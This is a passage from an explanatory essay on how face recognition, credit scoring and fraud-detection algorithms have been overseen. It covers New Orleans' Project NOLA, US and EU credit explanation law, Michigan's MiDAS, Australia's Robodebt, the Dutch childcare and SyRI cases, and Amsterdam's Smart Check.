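Officers also didn't mention face recognition in most of the police reports the Post obtained. Project NOLA is a private body with no city contract, so it doesn't have to give its records to defence lawyers. Nobody outside the organisation can tell how many people its software misidentified.

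The official procedure was slow and seldom useful. Police used it 13 times in its first nine months and got five possible names, two of them bad matches, and no arrests, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Project NOLA has claimed at least 34 arrests. So police had a good reason to prefer the alerts, but the city's restrictions probably didn't create the network. Lagarde founded Project NOLA in 2009 and bought his first face recognition cameras with an $87,000 bequest. Local businesses fed up with crime were happy to host them.

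Defenders of the arrangement deny that it broke the law. In the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face value*, Rafael Goyeneche points out that the rules let police use face recognition they neither requested nor controlled. The district attorney compared an alert to a tip from a neighbour looking out of her window. That fairly describes some alerts, but the Post found that police often asked Lagarde for help. In one case a detective sent him pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde used face recognition to find a name, and after police got a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list. A few days later a camera detected the man. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the face recognition.

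Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and about two months after the Post began asking for records. But Project NOLA staff still saw the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. State police and federal agencies kept receiving matches, and a proposed ordinance to expand and regulate police use stalled, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In December 2025 Lagarde was still sending the police "unsolicited" tips, he told NPR for Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

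Police had also kept asking for help. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025. The department dismissed a privacy researcher's complaints about those officers on the grounds that sending a photo was not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, presumes the practice continued into 2026 but has no records after November.

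### Did the bans reduce face recognition?

The bans in Austin and San Francisco probably reduced the number of searches. Miami, which had no ban, ran 2,500 searches in four years, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Austin has about twice as many people, and its officers received at least 13 results in a similar period. The true number would have to be almost 200 times higher to match Miami's. The comparison is rough, because Miami's police are unusually keen on the technology and there are no good figures for Austin before its ban. But officers who have to ask someone in another town to run a search will presumably do so less often than officers who have the program on their own computers.

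Fear of public backlash has also stopped some projects. Stanley reports that Chicago and Detroit bought live face recognition technology but never switched it on because they realised how much opposition it would cause.

In New Orleans, by contrast, restrictions on police did little to limit face recognition once a private group was willing to run it. Project NOLA's system produces hundreds of hits on busy days, compared with the 13 official searches in nine months.

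### Who could still say no

Regulators kept their authority over GM feed because inspectors can test any shipment when it enters the EU. A feed company can't avoid the rules by asking a neighbouring country to approve the crop, because the same rules cover the whole EU market. A city's authority, by contrast, ends at its boundary. Austin can discipline a detective who emails Leander, but it can't stop Leander's police from replying, and nobody can tell from a name in an email that software produced it.

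The European Food Safety Authority also doesn't need cheap soya, whereas a city relies on its police department both to solve crimes and to report the department's own violations. In New Orleans, the council had authority over the police but none over Project NOLA's watch list. Lagarde says the people who host his cameras provide the oversight, because they can unplug them. That power is real, but it belongs to bar owners who want the cameras, not to the people the cameras scan.

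Cities have since changed their rules in different directions. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed a measure that lets police use most new surveillance tools for a year before submitting a policy for approval, and continue after that unless the city's Board of Supervisors votes against it. The city's face recognition ban remained in place. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the board was due to consider further reducing oversight of surveillance technology.

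Austin's council tightened its rules in April 2026, passing a surveillance ordinance by 10 votes to 0 (Y'ALL, City Hall, 2026). The draft instructions for it, in City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), called for council approval before any department agrees with an outside body to use surveillance technology "or the information it provides". That would cover a formal deal with Leander, and probably a detective's email too, since the draft also required approval for new uses of such information. The draft also called for an annual report on serious violations, but the city manager would write it and would have to rely largely on the police to disclose the emails.

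## Credit scoring

City councils relied on the police to report their own use of face recognition. American credit law gives the people affected a larger role in oversight by requiring a lender that rejects an applicant to tell her so and give its reasons. She then knows there is a decision to check, even though she never sees the scoring program.

### From secret files to stated reasons

In the 1960s American credit bureaus kept files on millions of people and sold reports to lenders, insurers and employers. For some files, investigators collected gossip from neighbours about people's drinking or marriages. Bureaus commonly forbade customers to show a report to the person it described, so someone who lost a loan over a stranger's unpaid bill might never learn why. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, after hearings publicised such cases. The act required a lender that turned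 someone down because of a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it. The bureau had to tell people what was in their files and investigate entries they disputed.

The 1970 law gave people access to their credit files but did not make lenders explain their decisions. That duty grew out of anger at banks that often refused to lend to married women in their own names, or ignored a wife's income on the assumption that she would soon stop work. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned lending discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Lawmakers and courts expected this requirement to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct mistakes, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) from the Consumer Financial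 Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the rules under ECOA.

Public anger made the hidden system of credit scoring easier to see, and lenders kept using it. The added visibility was a form of improvement, but Congress had to require it.

### A scorecard with three factors

A credit score predicts whether someone will repay. Its developers take the records of past borrowers, mark those who fell seriously behind, and work out which facts best separated them from the rest. A traditional scorecard assigns points to each fact and adds them up. The one below is invented and much shorter than a real one.

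| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 110; one: 60; two or more: 20 |
| Share of credit card limit in use | Under 30%: 70; 30% to 80%: 50; over 80%: 25 |
| Age of oldest account | Over ten years: 65; three to ten years: 45; under three years: 25 |

Developers often scale the points so that adding a fixed number of them doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that number is 20, and that at the pass mark of 170, 16 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. An applicant with one late payment, a card at 90% of its limit and a six-year-old account scores 60 + 25 + 45 = 130. She is 40 points short, which halves the odds twice, to 4 to 1. The lender expects one in five people like her to default, compared with one in 17 at the pass mark, and turns her down.

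The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It can't simply write that her score was too low. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official interpretation of the rules, requires the lender to give every principal reason and to cite only factors that the system actually scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

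To choose the reasons, the lender can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. It can also use the average among all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give these results:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
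| Card limit in use | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 45 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 170 | 40 | 200 | 70 |

Under the first method, her card balance is the main problem, followed by her late payment. The second method reverses the order, because most applicants have no late payments but many of those who barely pass have one. Both methods are lawful. The age of her account lowers her score so little that the lender could reasonably leave it out.

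She can now do something about the refusal. If the late payment is a bureau's mistake, correcting it would raise her score to 180, and she would pass. Paying the card down to 20% of its limit would also let her pass, with 175, but paying it down to 50% would leave her at 155. The lender doesn't have to tell her any of this in the notice, because it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

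The reasons for a refusal would be much less useful if the applicant could not see the data behind them. When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also give her the bureau's contact details and tell her that she has a right to a free copy of the report, according to the Federal Reserve.

### Why machine learning makes this harder

A credit scorecard deducts the same number of points for a late payment regardless of what else is in the file, so anyone can find the reasons for a score by subtraction. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another, which makes the reasons harder to find.

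Suppose a model takes off 40 points when an applicant has a nearly full credit card and has also opened a new account in the past month, but takes off nothing for either fact alone. Changing either fact would restore all 40 points, so each appears responsible for the whole loss. The Shapley value, a common solution from game theory, considers every order in which the facts could be added and averages the points lost when each one is added. Here it assigns 20 points to each fact. This is a sensible way to divide the loss, but it doesn't show the applicant that changing one fact would be enough to recover all 40 points.

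Overlapping inputs can also hide the main reason for a low score. A model might contain ten slightly different measures of card use that each lower an applicant's score by four points, and four unrelated inputs that each lower it by six. Card use has lowered the score by 40 points in total, but a list of the four largest items would not mention it. The lender can group similar inputs before ranking them, but then the reasons depend partly on how it groups them.

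The CFPB warned in its 2022 circular that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders had to check that the approximation was accurate, which might not be possible for the least interpretable models. The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. The notice requirement therefore limited which models a lender could use. A second CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), addressed lenders that use AI but pick their reasons from a sample checklist, even when none of the listed reasons matches what the model did.

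### How often the files are wrong

The FTC ran the largest test of the credit reports behind the scores after Congress told it to study their accuracy. Researchers helped 1,001 volunteers review their reports from the three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and the volunteers disputed what looked wrong. According to the FTC, the company behind the widely used FICO score rescored the reports with possible errors, and researchers compared the original reports with those issued after the disputes.

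The FTC published a study of errors in consumer credit reports in February 2013. Twenty-six percent of participants found at least one error that might affect their score, and 5% had errors that could have meant worse terms for loans or insurance, according to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013). An Associated Press story, BenefitsPRO's *1 in 5 consumers had credit report error* (2013), gave a figure of one in five, which counts people whose reports a bureau changed after a dispute, so most of the complaints had some merit.

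If the 5% applied to 200 million adults with credit files, 10 million would have had a costly error. These errors remained after four decades of refusal notices. The participants read their reports with an expert, and people reading alone would presumably find fewer errors. The dispute process can correct many errors, but only after someone checks the report.

People usually check their credit reports after being refused credit. A Senate committee called the notice sent after a refusal the "primary tool" in the 1970 law for discovering mistakes in credit reports, but worried in 2003 that changes in lending had made it less effective. Many lenders were now charging people with poor scores more instead of rejecting them, and a worse offer generally didn't trigger a notice. The Federal Reserve and FTC cited this concern when they drew up rules for a separate notice about pricing. An applicant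 who gets a loan at 14% interest has less reason to open a notice than one who is refused.

### Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, opened an inquiry into Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

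The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed data on about 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied, according to Crowdfund Insider's *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple, Goldman Sachs Did* (2021). In March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) notes that the department had looked for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a policy that hurts one group more than another without a good enough business reason, regardless of intent.

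Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate* recounts that many of the people who complained had assumed that spouses who share accounts should get the same offer. Some shared a card only as authorised users, who can spend on it without owing the debt. A woman in that position may have a much thinner credit record than her husband, and a lender that scores them separately can lawfully offer her less. Linda Lacewell, who ran the department, still said that both credit scoring and the laws against discrimination in lending needed strengthening.

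The complaints led to some improvements. Banking Dive reports that the department found poor customer service and a lack of transparency. It also reports that the companies dropped a rule that made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. A low limit on a new card isn't ordinarily a refusal, so the law on notices had done little for these customers.

The inquiry needed both kinds of oversight, because complaints started it but only an inspector with everyone's data could establish that they pointed to the wrong explanation. Luck also helped start it, since spouses can compare their offers, which strangers rarely do, and one of the couples included a founder of the company.

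### When a score counts as a decision

European law has had to settle who makes the decision when one company computes a credit score and another relies on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions made entirely by computer and lets the people affected ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a dispute that began when a consumer was refused a loan because of his credit score and asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The bank could not explain a score it had not computed, so the applicant could not get a full explanation from either company.

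In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of that gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. It then returned the case to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring, according to Michalsons.

"Draws strongly" is vague enough that a bank could claim its staff treat the score as one consideration among several. Applicants can't test that claim because they have no way to get records of how often staff approve people with bad scores. California's rule against relying "solely" on AI to fire workers has a similar weakness.

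In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check of her credit. The court ruled that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the check had used and how, in terms she could understand, so a complicated formula was not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company thought the explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

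For the applicant in the scorecard example, such an answer could be that she would have passed if she had been using less than 30% of her card limit. That is more helpful than "card limit in use", which is all an American lender has to write. It also suits machine-learning models better, because a lender can change an input and rerun the model without working out how much each of hundreds of inputs contributed to the rejection.

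But Europeans have to ask for this explanation, while American lenders must give reasons for every refusal, or at least tell applicants how to get them. Few people would go to court over a €10 phone contract. The EU AI Act's checks on credit scoring would apply without anyone asking, but they don't start until December 2027.

### The American rollback

Since 2025 the US government has kept the refusal notice and removed much of the oversight around it.

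| Protection | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specific reasons for a refusal | Still required |
| CFPB circulars applying that duty to AI | Withdrawn on May 12, 2025 |
| Disparate-impact liability in the CFPB's ECOA rules | Removed from July 21, 2026; two lawsuits filed |
| FTC enforcement against disparate impact | Ended by August 2026 |
| Reasons for refusal in federal data on small-business loans | Dropped by a rule issued on May 1, 2026 |
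| State laws on disparate impact | Still in force in many states; mortgage lenders are suing over New Jersey's |

The two circulars were among 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew on one day. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The withdrawal did not change the underlying law, and a lender that sends false reasons still breaks that law. But a lender with an opaque model is no longer subject to federal guidance stating that complexity is no excuse, and it may judge that the CFPB is unlikely to enforce the law against it.

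The change to disparate impact goes further. For the first time in nearly 50 years, the federal position is that ECOA bans only intentional discrimination. The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). By then, the CFPB had told Congress that its examiners were looking for direct evidence of intent, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports.

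Such evidence will be rare when a program makes the decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves 700 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 equally reliable women because it heavily weights length of credit history. All 500 rejected women get a notice listing that factor, and every notice is true. Nobody at the lender wanted to reject women, so there is no incriminating email. An examiner with all 2,000 applications could see the gap, but under the new rule the gap alone would not violate ECOA.

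The CFPB mainly argues that the text of ECOA never provided for disparate-impact claims. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the agency also expects lower costs for lenders and says some of the savings may reach borrowers, but it concedes that some consumers may have less legal protection. Lenders raise a more serious objection to the old approach. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that liability for unequal results pushes lenders to take race into account, which federal law forbids. A lender that quietly adjusted its scores by race to avoid a lawsuit would support this argument. But disparate-impact law also lets a lender keep a policy that has a legitimate business justification, so a lender could defend its use of credit history if it really predicted repayment.

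Outsiders will also have less data. The small-business rule no longer requires lenders to report prices or reasons for refusal, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, so researchers will not be able to compare those reasons across lenders. Burlingham's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* notes that federal bank regulators have also adopted more flexible guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The practical effect of that change is harder to judge.

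None of this looks like a response to anger about AI. The stated reasons concern the meaning of the statute and the cost of compliance, and the FTC's decision, reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026), followed a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. Credit scoring had been closely overseen for decades and became less so within 15 months, without lenders having to hide or move the scores.

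Opponents are trying to reverse the rule in court. Fair housing groups sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

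States can fill part of the gap. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). In 2025 Massachusetts settled with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen borrowers (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). In a state without such protections, a rejected student would still get a letter with reasons, but her attorney general might have no case to bring.

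## Fraud detection in welfare and banking

American lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Welfare agencies and banks that suspect someone of fraud usually explain much less, because a good explanation would show fraudsters how to avoid detection next time. This gives these agencies and banks a better excuse for secrecy than most operators of back-end AI have, and their mistakes can harm people far more than being denied a loan would.

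### How a program picks suspects

A fraud detection program looks for warning signs in each claim or payment, gives it a score and sends the highest-scoring cases to an investigator. In the simplest systems, officials write the rules, such as one that flags anyone whose reported income differs from their tax records. A machine-learning system learns the warning signs from old cases that officials marked as honest or fraudulent. It may find patterns that no official had thought of, but it also reproduces the officials' habits in choosing whom to investigate. If they mostly investigated immigrants, most of the fraudsters in their files will be immigrants too.

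Even an accurate program accuses mostly innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them cheat. A program that detects 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants will flag 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so only about 15% of the people it flags are guilty. The result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| Share of claimants who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who cheated |
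|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 12% | 10,800 | 4,400 | 71% |

Several Dutch councils used a program that did much better than 15%. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that half of 100 people the program had flagged turned out to be cheating. An agency can also raise the score needed for a flag. If doing so cut detection to 60% of cheats and false alarms to 0.5% of honest people, a program screening 100,000 people, 1% of them cheats, would flag 600 cheats and 495 honest people. More than half of those flagged would be guilty, but 400 cheats would escape instead of 100.

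A list on which 15% of people have committed fraud is still useful to an investigator, who would find only one such person in every hundred by picking at random. It becomes dangerous when the agency treats being on the list as proof of fraud.

The case for secrecy is strongest against organised criminals, who can submit many false claims and learn from the ones that fail. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) strongly criticises welfare fraud algorithms but accepts that this threat is real. She cites an estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. Some used stolen identities and bots to claim in several states at once. If they had known which details triggered a check, they could presumably have stolen more.

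### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which searched claimants' records for discrepancies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, when MiDAS flagged a claimant, it sent her a questionnaire, determined whether she had committed fraud and started collecting money from her, including by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

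MiDAS used fixed logic trees to identify fraud. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it found fraud if a claimant didn't return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers. The agency often sent the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work, so the state could record someone as a fraudster for not reading a message.

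Gilman writes that over two years MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people and demanded penalties of 400%, and that more than a thousand of them declared bankruptcy. She also says that an audit found 93% of the accusations to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) applies the 93% more precisely, to reviewed cases that the computer system had decided. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review of about 28,000 cases from the same period, in which the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it checked that year. The overall error rate was therefore probably well below 93%, though still appalling for accusations of fraud. Some people whose fraud findings the agency reversed may also have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

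The main problem was that officials had set out to automate as many decisions as they could, and better software would not have fixed that. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, Bridge Michigan reported.

Many claimants learned they had been accused only when the state took their money. According to the district court, the state seized one man's tax refunds for three consecutive years on the basis of false fraud findings. The agency stopped using MiDAS alone to decide fraud cases in 2015, about two years after it began, but compensation took much longer. Victims filed a class action in September 2015. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the class could include only people from whom the state had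 first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, because the law gave victims six months to act. Most had missed that deadline.

That ruling explains why the $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, covers only about 3,000 people, a figure from *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Michigan had already repaid money it took wrongly but resisted paying damages. Attorney General Dana Nessel, who had called the agency's conduct "egregious" in her election campaign, appealed against the victims (Michigan Public, 2022). In a separate federal case, an appeals court cleared two of the agency's supervisors in June 2023, holding that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

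### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt used even simpler arithmetic than MiDAS. From July 2015, Australia's welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, averaging cuts her calculated entitlement to A$50. The system would then calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, when she owed nothing.

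In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she said he didn't owe.

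Robodebt is evidence against the view that invisibility is the main danger. Its victims got letters demanding money, and a journalist could explain the flaw in a sentence. The scheme had met heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government nevertheless kept averaging incomes for nearly three more years, until November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court test case it had no good answer to.

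Inspection also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, an official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled him, and another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. The Commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling against averaging in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so people bringing later appeals might never hear of them.

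Outsiders' power to compel evidence from officials made a large difference. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the robodebt scheme was unlawful, and preferred to call it a "stuff-up". Two years later, a royal commission with power to demand documents and question officials under oath reported "dishonesty and collusion". SBS reports that the A$112 million settlement in 2021 had not taken this information into account. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Gordon Legal, the victims' law firm, expected the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, about seven years after the scheme ended.

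The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) says that neither the framework nor the audit body existed by April. It describes a newer assessment system in which reviewers, including those at the tribunal, can only order another assessment by the same system. The government has done more about the dishonesty involved in Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission says the government has carried out recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies answer the Ombudsman.

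### Two Dutch systems

Writers often mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the court ruling against Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) together, but they involved different programs.

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check. The model adapted as it processed cases. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones and had no meaningful human oversight.

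Much of the damage came from what officials did after the model picked a family. For years they demanded back a whole year's benefit over a minor error, such as a small unpaid contribution, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. They often refused payment plans to parents they suspected of acting deliberately. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Picking families at random would have spread the suffering more fairly, but each family picked would have faced the same demand. Politicians had pressed for this toughness after newspapers reported in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were stealing Dutch benefits, so public anger at fraudsters helped to create the harm.

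Parents knew about their debts but not about the risk model. Their lawyers, the national ombudsman and journalists exposed the harsh treatment between about 2014 and 2018. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority revealed how the tax authority had used nationality, after an investigation that gave it access to internal records. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, and a compensation scheme for tens of thousands of parents followed.

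SyRI was a government system for linking records on welfare, tax, housing, work and much else. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked, as far as the state would explain. SyRI gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. Anyone whose total passed a cut-off could be the subject of a risk report, which agencies might use to start an investigation. By the time of the judgment, SyRI had been used only in areas the government considered problem districts.

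The system was far less visible than Robodebt. The government announced each project in an official gazette but did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them that could stay in a register for two years. As a result, almost nobody was in a position to complain. A coalition of civil society groups and two individuals challenged the law itself, suing in March 2018 and winning in February 2020.

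The groups were therefore able to stop SyRI, the least visible of the four welfare systems, without first finding a victim. But officials had already used it or its forerunners in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*, supporters hailed the ruling as pioneering because no court anywhere had previously stopped a digital welfare system for violating human rights. Parliament has since passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

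### Bank fraud screening

Banks screen far more decisions than any welfare agency but face much less protest. Customers generally want their bank to catch thieves, and most false alarms end when they confirm a payment by text message. Because fraud affects well under 0.1% of European card payments, banks can't avoid many false alarms. If only 2% of flagged payments are fraudulent, as in the top row of the table above, 98 of every 100 messages are needless. The screening is still worthwhile if a message is the only consequence for those customers.

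Freezing or closing an account does much more harm, because the customer may be unable to pay her rent or receive her wages. She may also never find out why, since banks in the United States and Britain generally aren't allowed to tell a customer that they have reported her for suspected money laundering. American law on refusal notices doesn't require an explanation either, because it covers credit, not current accounts.

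Banks also have an incentive to be overcautious, because missed fraud costs them money, while customers bear most of the harm when an account is wrongly frozen. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim.

During the pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits for several states on prepaid cards. In 2020 it began using a crude automatic fraud filter that froze the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong. In July 2022 two federal regulators fined the bank $225 million and ordered it to compensate the victims. Their situation resembled that of the victims in Michigan, but they got a remedy sooner, about two years after the filter started, because American bank regulators can examine a bank's systems and fine it without waiting for a class action.

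European lawmakers have exempted this kind of screening from the strictest ordinary rules in the AI Act. The act lists programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The accompanying recital, which is meant to explain the law, says that systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, but gives no argument. Lawmakers probably didn't want to burden a task they had already made compulsory, since EU payment rules oblige banks to monitor transactions for fraud.

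From December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover programs that banks use to assess whether a loan applicant is likely to repay. Because of the exception, they won't cover programs that detect fraudulent applications, though either kind can lead a bank to reject the same applicant. Data protection law still applies to both. The act treats welfare more strictly, and its high-risk list includes programs that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

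The Bank of America case suggests that bank fraud models still get some oversight despite the exemption. But financial regulators have strong reasons to worry about banks that miss fraud, and less reason to look for groups of customers whom a model wrongly flags.

### Amsterdam invites inspection

Amsterdam let outsiders examine a fraud model while the city was still developing it. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and sent any that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents in January 2023. According to its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city complied immediately, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year of argument.

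Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Its developers chose a type of machine learning that lets people see how each fact affects the score. They wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those they did investigate, and treat groups fairly. The first version was nevertheless biased, although the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the measure:

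| Measure of the first model | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound claims who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch citizens on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. When the true rate of faulty claims differs between groups, a model generally can't be fair on all these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure, reasoning that unjustified investigations are a burden the city should spread evenly.

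To reduce the bias, developers made the model give less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had done something wrong, and more weight to those in which they had done nothing wrong. On the old data, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the change widened that gap.

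The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the share that found a problem hardly improved.

Base rates probably explain part of the excess. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If 7% was also the true rate of faulty claims, a program that caught 90% of faulty claims and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones would be correct in about 95% of its flags in the training data but only 58% in real life. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, according to Lighthouse Reports, but the new bias would have been harder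 to fix.

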